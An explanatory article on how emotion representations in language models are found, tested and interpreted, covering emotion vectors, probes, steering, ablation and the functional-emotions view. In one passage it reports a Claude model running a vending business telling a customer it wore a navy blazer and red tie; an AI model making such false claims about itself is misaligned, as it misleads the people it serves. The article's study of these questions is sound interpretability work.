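# Stable emotion representations in artificial neural networks

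## What a stable emotion representation would be

An emotion representation in an artificial neural network is a pattern in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a particular emotion, such as fear or joy. Most research on these patterns concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from text to predict how a text continues. Researchers have found patterns in these models for fear, joy, desperation and well over a hundred other emotion words. The fear pattern, for example, grows stronger when a passage involves fear. Artificially strengthening or weakening a pattern can change what the model writes.

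It is less clear how dependable the patterns are. A pattern that accompanies fear in short stories may not accompany it in emails, in another model, or twenty messages later in the same conversation. Researchers use "stable" to describe consistency across any of these changes, and they also use "fear" to mean several different things.

### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It first converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding. In Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, each embedding has 4,608 numbers. The word "bank" starts with the same embedding whether the text is about rivers or mortgages.

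The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 46 of them in Gemma 2 27B. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, which is how the numbers for "bank" come to reflect the word "river" a few words back. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each token position separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each adds its result to a running total, so that after layer 31 the list at one token position is

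h₃₁ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₃₁ + m₃₁)

where h₀ is the embedding, and a and m are what attention and the MLP contributed at each layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and the whole process starts again.

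An activation is the list of numbers at a given layer. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic note that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. But each token position has its own stream, and only attention can move information from an earlier position to a later one. This restriction matters a good deal for whether a model could be in a lasting emotional state.

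### A concept as a direction

An activation of 4,608 numbers is a point in a space of 4,608 dimensions. Suppose that text about fear pushes the point consistently one way, whatever else the text is about. Then fear corresponds to a direction in that space. The usual way to look for it is to average: take the mean activation over many passages about fear, subtract the mean over passages about all the emotions under study, and the remainder is the emotion vector for fear. To see how much of it a new activation h contains, multiply h by the vector v number by number and add up the products:

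v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v₄₆₀₈h₄₆₀₈

A large positive sum means the activation lies far along the fear direction. This sum is about the simplest possible probe, a function that reads a property from activations. Researchers can also use v for steering. They add a multiple of v to the residual stream while the model runs and check whether its writing becomes fearful.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call something a feature only if it predicts when a concept is present and changing it changes behaviour related to that concept. The linear representation hypothesis is that directions can meet both conditions. In its strong form, all concepts are best represented as directions, and in its weak form, only some are. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak form in the success of linear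 probes and steering, but also enough counterexamples that they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law.

Finding a direction that represents a concept does not rule out other representations of it. For example, researchers have found one direction that makes a model refuse requests or stop refusing them, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways. The same applies to fear. Networks also seem to encode more concepts than they have dimensions, although this is a hypothesis. If they do, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and a reading for fear would pick up traces of unrelated concepts.

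### From word ratings to named emotions

Researchers looked for emotion in the statistics of language long before transformers. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood had people rate words on scales between opposites, such as good and bad, and found that evaluation and activity were among the main factors behind their ratings. These are roughly what emotion researchers now call valence (how pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (how activated or calm). In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) traces this research from Osgood to static word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Researchers could recover people's valence and arousal ratings from these embeddings. In 2016 Hollis and Westbury found that valence, but not arousal, was among the main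 dimensions along which the embeddings varied.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that single unit classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value made the network write reviews to match, although the negative ones sometimes contained a kind sentence. This "sentiment neuron" was not equally stable across all kinds of text. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), reports that the model performed worse the further a text departed from reviews.

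*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found that transformers represent sentiment along a direction spread over many units. Five methods of finding this direction gave similar results. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the directions they produced had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A random direction scored below 0.03 against all of them. Deleting the sentiment direction from a model's activations removed 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Nearly half of that loss came from deleting it at the commas alone. The model apparently stores a summary of the preceding clause at each comma, so measuring only the emotional words will miss much of what the model uses.

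All of this work concerned good versus bad. From 2025, several groups began studying named emotions, and in April 2026 a team at Anthropic published vectors for 171 of them in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most later studies use this one as their main point of comparison.

### Four accounts of emotion

Theorists have no agreed description of human fear to compare a network with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker judges the bear dangerous, her heart speeds up, she has an unpleasant feeling, her eyes widen, she is inclined to run, and she can attend to nothing else. Theorists disagree about which of these parts make her state fear and about what unites them.

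Basic emotion theorists, most famously Paul Ekman, hold that a small set of emotions evolved, each a program that triggers many changes within a split second. Ekman's core list was happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Each should have a signature, a pattern of changes in face, body and action unique to that emotion. The main evidence is that people in dozens of countries, shown photographs of faces and a short list of emotion words, tend to match them the same way. Critics reply that a short list inflates agreement and that actors' posed faces are a poor guide to the expressions people make in daily life. Researchers still dispute whether brains and bodies show these signatures. A network that represented emotions this way would have a pattern for fear that was clearly distinct from its pattern for anger.

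Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, placed emotion words around a circle, with valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical. Pleasure is at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135° and displeasure at 180°, and the lower half continues through depression, sleepiness and relaxation. On this view, naming an emotion largely means giving its position, and neighbouring emotions shade into each other. The model puts fear and anger in almost the same place because both are unpleasant and highly activated, even though a frightened person typically backs away and an angry one advances.

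Appraisal theorists can separate those two. The same event can frighten one person and amuse another, so they conclude that emotions follow from how someone evaluates a situation. Magda Arnold, who introduced the idea in 1960, distinguished emotions by whether a thing is good or bad, present or absent, and easy or hard to attain or avoid. Fear comes from something bad that has not happened yet and would be hard to avoid. Richard Lazarus later added who deserves blame or credit, which helps account for guilt, and Klaus Scherer listed sixteen checks. Critics have long objected that the evidence consists mostly of people's reports, which may only reveal what people think makes an emotion appropriate. This objection is stronger for a language model, because what people think about emotions is exactly what a network can learn from their writing.

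Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion rejects the idea that each emotion has its own mechanism. People are always in some state of pleasantness and activation, which Russell calls core affect. In Barrett's account, a person becomes afraid when the brain uses the concept "fear" to make sense of unpleasant, activated sensations. The ingredients are not specific to fear, so the theory predicts that two instances of fear may have little in common in the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the standard objections, to which Barrett has replied: the theory confuses having an emotion with labelling it, implies that adults can't be wrong about what they feel, and seems to deny emotions to infants and animals. Because Barrett treats the concept as part of what makes the emotion, she draws the line between knowing about fear and being afraid in a different place than Ekman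 does.

### Concept, recognition, expression and state

Distinguishing a state of fear from the concept, recognition and expression of fear is still useful in work on networks. The concept is general knowledge about fear, such as that danger causes it, that it makes people hide, and that it is closer to dread than to boredom. A model needs this concept to write a dictionary entry for fear, even though nobody involved is afraid. Recognition applies the concept to a particular individual, as when a reader infers from a character's shaking hands that she is frightened. Expression means producing the outward signs of fear, which an actor can do while calm and a novelist can do for several characters in one scene. A state of fear is a condition of one individual that lasts for a time and changes how that individual processes what comes next. For example, a hiker who has just escaped a bear hears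 a twig snap differently from one who never met the bear, though she may not show her fear to her companions.

The different roles of an emotion representation are hard to separate in a language model because the same text usually requires several at once. To continue a horror story, a model has to use the concept of fear, keep track of who is frightened, and write the screams. The same emotion vector could become more active in all three tasks, so a high reading does not show which of them the model is doing. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that current evidence supports the existence of emotion concepts but not of complete artificial emotions. Whether a network feels anything is a separate question that these readings do not answer.

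### Five meanings of "stable"

Researchers have called emotion representations stable in five senses. The first four concern whether a representation keeps the same meaning across contexts, just as 30 degrees on a reliable thermometer means the same thing in every room. The fifth concerns whether the represented emotion persists over time, as the warmth in a room might.

A stable emotion representation most often means one that holds across situations and texts. Researchers make a fear vector, for example, from one set of passages and check whether it responds to fear in passages with different plots, different wording or another language. Tigges and colleagues derived a sentiment direction from sixty English adjectives, and it picked out sensible positive and negative words in the opening of Harry Potter in French. Such tests have to rule out a vector that responds to words like "dark" and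 "scream" rather than to fear.

Stability across layers can mean that the direction stays the same from layer to layer, or only that the emotions keep the same arrangement, with fear near dread and far from calm. Even along a fixed direction, the reading at one word may change as later layers take in more of the context. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 negated phrases such as "You never fail". In GPT-2 small, along one of their directions, the readings at 96% of the negated words switched sign between the first layer and the tenth. The early reading reflects the word "fail", while the later one reflects the meaning of the whole phrase.

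A representation can also be stable across training stages or across models. An assistant is trained from the weights of a base model, which has only learned to predict text, so a direction in one is at least roughly comparable with the same direction in the other. Separately trained models don't share a coordinate system. As Elhage and colleagues note, rotating a model's entire residual stream, along with everything that reads from it and writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The individual numbers in a fear vector therefore mean nothing outside their own model, but researchers can compare how vectors are arranged, because rotation preserves the angles between them. Barez and colleagues find good support for the claim that different models arrive at similar computations, and much less for the stronger claim that their internal representations converge. The similarity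 measures used to support the stronger claim have proved fragile.

An emotion representation is stable across speakers if the same direction marks fear in the user, in a character and in the model's own replies. If the direction is identical for everyone, it cannot by itself show who is afraid, so the model needs another way to tell people apart. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has distinct representations for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's, and the directions for the present speaker overlap with those from third-person stories.

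Stability over time within a conversation means that the measured level of an emotion stays raised after the words that raised it have passed. Radford and colleagues used an older, recurrent design, which passes one running state from each character to the next and so carries information forward by default. A transformer starts each token position from that token's embedding, so fear lasts only if attention repeatedly brings it forward from earlier positions.

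A short story shows how these can differ. Mara lies under the floorboards and holds her breath while a soldier searches the room above. He is bored, finds nothing and goes to lunch. A user pastes this story into a chat and then asks how many grams of flour there are in two cups.

Suppose a fear vector made from quite different stories has a high reading at "holds her breath". The vector has passed a test across texts, without any emotion word to help. But if the reading is just as high on the words about the soldier's lunch, the vector marks a frightening scene rather than a frightened person, and it fails the test across speakers. At the question about flour, the reading falls back to its usual level. This is a failure if the vector is supposed to track a lasting state, but correct if it is supposed to recognize emotion in the current text, since nobody in the question about flour is afraid.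 When the user then asks whether Mara got away, the reading jumps up again. This still would not show that a state had lasted, because attention can retrieve the information from the story when the question requires it.

In a different network, the vector's activation might stay high through the question about flour and make the answer oddly cautious, which looks much more like a state. But if the same vector activates just as readily for stories about rage, the lasting state was not specifically fear and may have been only unpleasant arousal.

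## How emotion representations are found and tested

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found the 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging over stories. The hard part is making sure that an average over frightening stories reflects fear rather than the stories' plots, stock phrases or writing style. Most of the method, and nearly all of the later testing, deals with this problem.

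### The standard recipe

The Anthropic team first had Sonnet 4.5 write stories. Each prompt gave a topic, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice or a neighbour wanting to install a fence, and an emotion for the character to feel. The model wrote 12 stories for each pairing of 100 topics with an emotion, or 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. Every emotion had the same topics, so evictions were no more common as a topic in the "desperate" stories than in the "calm" ones.

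The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, and required the stories to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. In one "desperate" story, David's rent check has bounced, he has refreshed his bank account every hour for two days, and he takes his gaming console to a pawn shop. The ban keeps the vector from merely detecting the word "desperate", but it doesn't prevent clichés. In two of the five sample "nervous" stories in the appendix, a character wipes their palms on their jeans, so a vector made from stories like these may partly represent sweaty palms.

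The team read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that they conveyed the intended emotion. Hollowell regenerated the whole set from the published prompts, coded a sample of the same size, and judged that 298 of the 300 stories clearly showed the intended emotion. None of the 300 used the banned word.

Next, the team ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream at every layer. For each story they averaged the activations over all token positions from the 50th onward, since by then the emotion should be apparent. Call that average xₑ,ᵢ for story i about emotion e. The mean for the emotion is

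μₑ = (xₑ,₁ + xₑ,₂ + … + xₑ,₁₂₀₀) / 1200

and the raw emotion vector is

vₑ = μₑ − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ₁₇₁) / 171

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common, such as being short English fiction by Claude. The result is the difference between a fear story and the average emotional story, not between a fear story and unemotional text.

The raw vectors still responded to some things that had nothing to do with emotion, so the team added a clean-up step. They generated dialogues with no emotional content at all (the prompt banned even "I'd be happy to help") and applied principal component analysis, or PCA, to the activations. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The team took the leading directions u₁ to uₖ, enough to cover 50% of the variance in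 the neutral dialogues, and removed them from each emotion vector:

ṽₑ = vₑ − (u₁ · vₑ)u₁ − … − (uₖ · vₑ)uₖ

where each u has length 1. The reasoning is that whatever makes one emotionless dialogue differ from another cannot be emotion. The cleaned vectors are the ones the team used for most of its experiments, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

### A toy example

Suppose a model's activations had only three numbers, and the mean activations for three emotions were:

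- fear: (4, 1, 2)
- joy: (0, 1, 2)
- sadness: (2, 4, 2)

The average of the three vectors is (2, 2, 2). Subtracting it gives (2, −1, 0) for fear, (−2, −1, 0) for joy and (0, 2, 0) for sadness. The third number was the same for every emotion, perhaps because it reflects dramatic prose, so the subtraction reduces it to zero, as intended.

Now suppose neutral dialogues vary mainly along the second axis. Projecting that axis out leaves fear at (2, 0, 0) and joy at (−2, 0, 0), but it erases sadness, which becomes (0, 0, 0). The cosine similarity between fear and joy falls from −0.6 to −1, so they now look like perfect opposites. This could happen in a real model if the second axis tracked how slow and quiet a text is, which varies among neutral dialogues and also helps to mark sadness.

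Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, measured the effect of the clean-up in two small Qwen 2.5 models, using vectors for eight emotions from a public set of emotion-labelled texts. In the smaller model, the clean-up raised the vectors' average score for picking out the right emotion from 0.616 to 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the layer they studied, a single direction accounted for 99.74% of the variance in neutral text, so the 50% rule removed only that one. But when they used the readings to classify tweets as positive or negative, accuracy fell slightly, from 88.66% with the raw vectors to 87.99% with the cleaned ones. The clean-up seems well worth doing in these models, though it loses a little information about sentiment. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings hold with or without the clean-up.

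### Trained classifiers

Averaging makes no attempt to find whatever separates the emotions best. A trained linear classifier does. In its simplest form it estimates the probability that an activation h comes from a text about fear as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels. A classifier can find a faint signal that averaging misses. For the same reason it will exploit any accident of the dataset. If most of the frightened characters in the training texts are children, a classifier for childhood will do quite well.

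The Anthropic team wanted a probe for what a character feels even when the text does not express it, so they trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters showed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. The classifier chose among 15 emotions, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On dialogues held back from training, it was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 39% of the time when the character discussed a neutral topic. But when the team ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings contained little discernible emotion. The held-back dialogues did not reveal this failure because they came from the same prompts as the training dialogues and shared their incidental patterns.

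Perfect classifier accuracy can also be a reason for doubt. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 3.2 3B to respond to everyday events with one of six emotions, and a linear classifier separated the six perfectly at the first layer. Because the prompt instructed the model to express the emotion, the classifier may have detected only the instruction.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check whether a probe is learning the task itself. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. In Hewitt and Liang's version, each word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. An emotion version might label every eviction story "joy" and every story about a lost heirloom "anger". If the probe learns the arbitrary labels nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about how the network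 organizes emotion. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that information is present in the activations, and the central objection in Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review of probing is that a network can carry information it never uses.

Sparse autoencoders avoid labels altogether. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions,

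h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

with nearly all of the amounts f equal to zero for any given token. Researchers look at the texts where a particular direction is in use and, if these are mostly frightening, label it "fear". Nobody has to decide in advance which emotions exist, which is a real advantage given how little emotion theorists agree on. But the label is one person's reading of some examples, and a larger dictionary may split the same direction into several. The Sonnet 4.5 emotion vectors are averages, not features of this kind.

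### Where the vectors respond, and which words they promote

The simplest test of an emotion vector is to measure its activity across a large amount of text that wasn't written for the test, then read the passages where it is most active. Sofroniew and colleagues did this and also tried prompts that differ only in a number, such as the dose of Tylenol someone has taken. If the fear vector's activity rises with the dose, it can't be responding only to frightening words.

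Hollowell ran Gemma 2 27B on 47,274 documents to see where emotion vectors read highest. The passages generally fit the emotion, but about half of the 171 vectors had their single highest reading on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank or a word like "the". Some of this happens with any direction, since 200 random directions peaked on such tokens about two-thirds of the time. Among the top documents, 148 contained the vector's own emotion word, but the peak fell on that word in only 9. Sixteen vectors for kinds of fear often peaked at the same places, many of them descriptions of racing hearts, as one might expect of vectors built from stories full of pounding pulses. Papers in this field often show text shaded by activation. Hollowell's counts suggest that this shading is more reliable over a whole passage than at its brightest token.

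Researchers can also interpret a vector by multiplying it by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores. This shows which tokens the vector would make more likely. For the "desperate" vector in Sonnet 4.5, these include "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". This is evidence that the vector pushes the model toward these words, but it provides little information about which texts activate the vector.

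The readout is also easy to get wrong. Most models rescale their activations just before this matrix, and in Gemma the rescaling multiplies some numbers by as much as 82. When Hollowell applied this rescaling to the emotion vectors, the word "guilt" disappeared from the top five for "guilty". Results also vary by layer. At layer 22, the typical emotion word ranked around 23,700th among the 256,000 tokens for its own vector, compared with around 5,400th at layer 23. A vector may be unreadable only because its layer doesn't yet use the format of the output, so an unreadable vector is not evidence that the layer lacks information about emotion.

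### Comparing geometries

PCA on the emotion vectors shows the main ways in which they differ. Researchers then check whether the leading directions line up with people's ratings of valence and arousal. A match shows that valence and arousal are large differences within the chosen set of emotions. The result can depend on which emotions are included. Hollowell's second component matched arousal with all 171 emotions, but in two thirds of random subsets of 27 emotions, a different component matched it.

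To compare two models, or two layers, researchers usually use representational similarity analysis. They compute the cosine similarity of every pair of emotions in the first model, do the same in the second, and correlate the two lists. In the toy model, the list would be −0.6 for fear and joy, −0.45 for fear and sadness, and −0.45 for joy and sadness. Because the method uses only angles, it works for models that don't share a coordinate system. It shows whether two models arrange the emotions alike, but not whether they use these representations in similar ways. Each emotion appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent and ordinary significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence.

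Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares activations directly. The researcher runs the same texts through both networks and puts the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each text and with each column's average subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if one network's activations are rotated. It gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. In a model like Khan and colleagues' smaller Qwen, where one direction holds nearly all of the variance in neutral text, a high CKA could say almost nothing about emotion.

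These comparisons need a baseline because emotion words are already sensibly arranged before any of the network's layers run. Hollowell tested this by repeating the procedure with Gemma's static token embeddings in place of its activations. "Afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the embeddings, compared with 0.987 at layer 31. The match between the leading component and human valence ratings was 0.48 with the embeddings and 0.72 at layer 31. The match for arousal rose much more, from 0.18 to 0.67. An orderly arrangement of emotions is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond the vocabulary of the stories, and the improvement over this baseline is more informative.

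### Steering and ablation

None of the tests so far changes the network, so none can show that an emotion vector affects what it does. Steering adds the vector while the model runs:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, so α = 0.05 means the added vector is 5% as long as the activation. If the output changes, the later layers are sensitive to that direction, but the model's activations might never move that far along it without the intervention. Strengths are hard to compare between studies because some researchers add the vector at one layer and others at many.

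Strong steering degrades a model's text. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, tracked this with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. As the steering strength rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the perplexity of Llama 3.2 3B's output rose from about 15 to 1,870, and the text became incoherent. In the base version of Gemma 3 1B, perplexity fell from 40 to 25. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good text, however, because repetition is very predictable, and strongly steered Gemma 3 models repeated single words, as in "contentment contentment". An emotion classifier might well score that output as happy, so researchers also need to read the text. An effect that already appears at low strengths, while the writing is still normal, is much stronger evidence.

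The usual control is a push of the same size in a random direction. Khan and colleagues steered their smaller Qwen model toward positive emotion while it classified tweets, and measured how much its preference for the answer "positive" shifted. At a strength of 5%, the cleaned vector shifted this preference by 0.393 and the raw vector by 0.112. The most effective of 50 random directions shifted it by 0.187, so only the cleaned vector had a larger effect than all the random directions.

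Random directions are a fairly weak control, however, because most of them affect nothing in particular, so a direction for an unrelated concept makes a stricter one. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a study of an artificially injected pain direction, made directions for the ocean, bread and music and scaled them to the same length. If adding "bread" changed a model's behaviour as much as adding "pain", the effect would have little to do with pain.

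Ablation removes the vector's component from the activation:

h′ = h − (v · h)v/‖v‖²

If performance drops, the model was relying on something in that direction, but if it doesn't, the model may still hold the same information elsewhere. With several vectors, researchers remove the whole space they span. When Khan and colleagues removed the space of all eight emotions, the smaller model's accuracy on tweets fell by 9.33 percentage points, compared with 0.78 for random spaces of the same dimension. But the emotion space held far more of the activation, so removing it made a change about six times as large as removing a random space. Once they scaled the removals to equal size, removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by only 2.39 points more than removing a random one. On sentences from film reviews, the difference was 0.66 points, which could be due to chance. The effect on tweets may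 not be specific to emotion either, because the emotion space contained 59% of the direction separating positive from negative tweets, compared with about 1% for a random space.

Researchers can also ablate, or switch off, parts of the network. Wang and colleagues ablated the neurons that contributed most to an emotion vector. Ablating two to four per layer sharply lowered activation along the vector, and ablating up to 128 had little further effect. This test measured activation rather than the generated text, so it identifies the neurons that produce the vector but doesn't show that emotional writing depends on them. They then activated the same parts with no emotional instruction in the prompt, to test whether these were sufficient as well as necessary. Activation patching disturbs the model less than either method because it replaces an activation with one the model produced naturally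 on another text, for example by copying an activation from a frightening story into a calm one.

### How far the choice of method moves the result

Of eight recent papers that Hollowell reviewed, only one followed the Sonnet 4.5 method exactly. The others changed the texts, the position at which they read the activations, the baseline they subtracted, or all three.

| Study | Texts | Position read | Baseline subtracted |
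|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 1,200 stories per emotion | Average from the 50th token | Mean over 171 emotions |
| Jeong | 10 generated stories or 3 prepared passages per emotion | Middle of the story or end of the passage | Mean over neutral text |
| Wang and colleagues | Prompts asking for six different emotions about the same event | Last token | Mean over the six emotions for each event |
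| Khan and colleagues | 7,417 labelled texts in total | Average over the whole text | Mean over the other seven emotions |
| *All Quiet on the Neural Front* | 30 first-person sentences per emotion, ending "I feel:" | Last token | Mean over neutral sentences |

Jeong tested how much such choices matter in small models by comparing two methods. In the first, the model wrote ten stories for each of 20 emotions, and Jeong took the activation halfway through each story. In the second, the model read three prepared passages per emotion, and Jeong took the activation at the last token. Jeong then measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of emotion vectors, where a lower number means more distinct emotions. Writing gave a lower similarity than reading in all seven models that allowed a comparison. The difference was largest in SmolLM2 1.7B (0.357 for writing and 0.665 for reading) and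 smallest in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B (0.633 and 0.668). The two methods also differ in the number of texts and the token position, so writing itself may not explain the result.

The layer mattered even more. In SmolLM2, the average similarity was 0.960 a quarter of the way through the model, 0.357 halfway, 0.407 at three-quarters and 0.930 at the end. Someone who measured only the first or last of these layers would conclude that the model hardly distinguishes one emotion from another.

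Happy and sad did not point in opposite directions in any of the small models. The lowest similarity between them was 0.322, and Jeong suggests that small models may lack the capacity to organize emotions by valence. A simpler possible explanation is that Jeong subtracted the mean of neutral stories, so every vector keeps whatever emotional stories have in common. If neutral stories in the toy model average (1, 1, 0), subtracting that mean gives (3, 0, 2) for fear and (−1, 0, 2) for joy. Their similarity goes from −0.6 to +0.12, although the model has not changed. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* also uses a neutral baseline, and its pain direction is closer to joy (0.24) than to anger (0.16), possibly for the same reason.

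The Sonnet 4.5 method has the opposite bias because it measures the vectors from their own average. Vectors measured this way must sum to zero, so some have to point away from others. For twenty vectors of equal length, the average cosine similarity between pairs is exactly −1/19, or about −0.05, in any model. The presence of opposites is therefore uninformative, though which emotions are opposed is still informative.

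A follow-up, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), used representational similarity to test whether different methods find the same arrangement of emotions in the same model. The correlation between the writing and reading methods was 0.355 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.091 in Mistral 7B. Varying eight details of the writing method, including the number of stories, the layer and the baseline, lowered the correlation to between 0.02 and 0.03, which is almost no resemblance. When the only change was storing the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, the correlation was still only 0.527 in Llama and 0.215 in Mistral. Part of that drop may come from the stories, since rounding can change what the model writes as well as how it represents the text.

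When Jeong instead kept the method the same and changed the model, the correlations among five instruction-tuned models from different developers and generations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The method made more difference than the model, so when two studies of emotion vectors use different methods and disagree, the disagreement may be due entirely to the methods rather than the networks.

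## The view that language models have functional emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has functional emotions, which they define as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion". The definition also requires that abstract representations of emotion concepts mediate these patterns. For example, a model with functional desperation must act somewhat as a desperate person would, partly because of an internal representation of desperation. A program that prints "I'm so sorry!" after every error doesn't qualify, because nothing inside it represents regret.

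This definition does not include feeling. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* compares it with the way people talk about a laptop's memory. A laptop stores an image and retrieves it later, but nobody thinks the laptop experiences remembering.

### Why a text predictor would represent emotions

A base model learns to predict what people wrote, and what people write depends on their emotions. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. In a novel, a woman whose husband comes home three hours late might hug him if she was frightened, or throw his dinner away if she was furious. A model can predict the next sentence better if it represents which emotion applies, and a representation of fury that helps it predict novels will also help it predict emails.

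Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend this argument to AI assistants. In one example, the base model of Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needed some representation of what each of them wanted. Marks and colleagues think that post-training refines one of the many characters a base model can write, a helpful assistant.

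Developers can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. They also suggest that post-training may adapt the emotion concepts the model has already learned to guide the assistant's behaviour, much as emotions help guide people.

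If this account is right, assistants should show human traits that nobody trained into them, and they do show some. When asked why humans crave sugar, Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards emotional language. People who rate answers may reward it indirectly by preferring warm ones, but it is hard to see why anyone would have rewarded panic.

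Activations also provide some evidence that post-training keeps much of the base model's concepts, since sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the assistant made from it. Marks and colleagues note that this evidence may be biased, because concepts that first appear in post-training may be harder to interpret, in which case researchers will mostly find the inherited ones. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. Lindsey and Olah co-wrote both this work and the emotion paper, so the two don't provide independent support for the same view.

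### What the vectors respond to

The argument so far gives a reason to expect language models to have general emotion concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues tested their vectors on public text collections and chatbot conversation logs, and the passages with the highest readings illustrated the matching emotions. They show selected snippets but don't count the misses. Hollowell's counts in Gemma give a better idea of how often such readings are wrong.

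The team then wrote twelve user messages, each meant to imply one emotion without naming it, and measured the emotion vectors at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. A message about a daughter's first steps raised the activation of the "happy" vector, one about a dog's death raised "sad", and one about a break-in while the user's phone was almost dead raised "afraid". The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages, which the team links to the assistant's tendency to reply with empathy. Activations at this token therefore seem to combine the emotion in the message with the tone of the coming reply.

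The test has only twelve messages, and some contain fairly emotional language. The "angry" message ends with "I want to scream" and the "guilty" one with "I feel terrible", so a vector that responded only to vocabulary might do well on these.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well a story's vocabulary alone identifies its emotion. The 709 stories, covering twelve emotions, came from a separate replication that had generated them with Anthropic's prompt and a small Qwen model. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its words' static embeddings, ignoring word order, and made emotion vectors from these averages. On stories about new topics, the vectors identified the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Even vectors made only from the embeddings of the twelve emotion words were right 28–33% of the time.

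The ban on naming the emotion does little to prevent this. One of Anthropic's "desperate" stories is about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and wife. The word "desperate" never appears, but many of the words that usually surround it do. Anthropic hasn't released its full set of stories, so nobody can compare Sonnet 4.5 with static embeddings on the same texts. Still, Barenholtz has shown that recognizing emotions in stories that don't name them is weak evidence for anything more than word associations.

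The prompts that vary only a number are much better evidence. As Sofroniew and colleagues raised the Tylenol dose in the prompt from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell.

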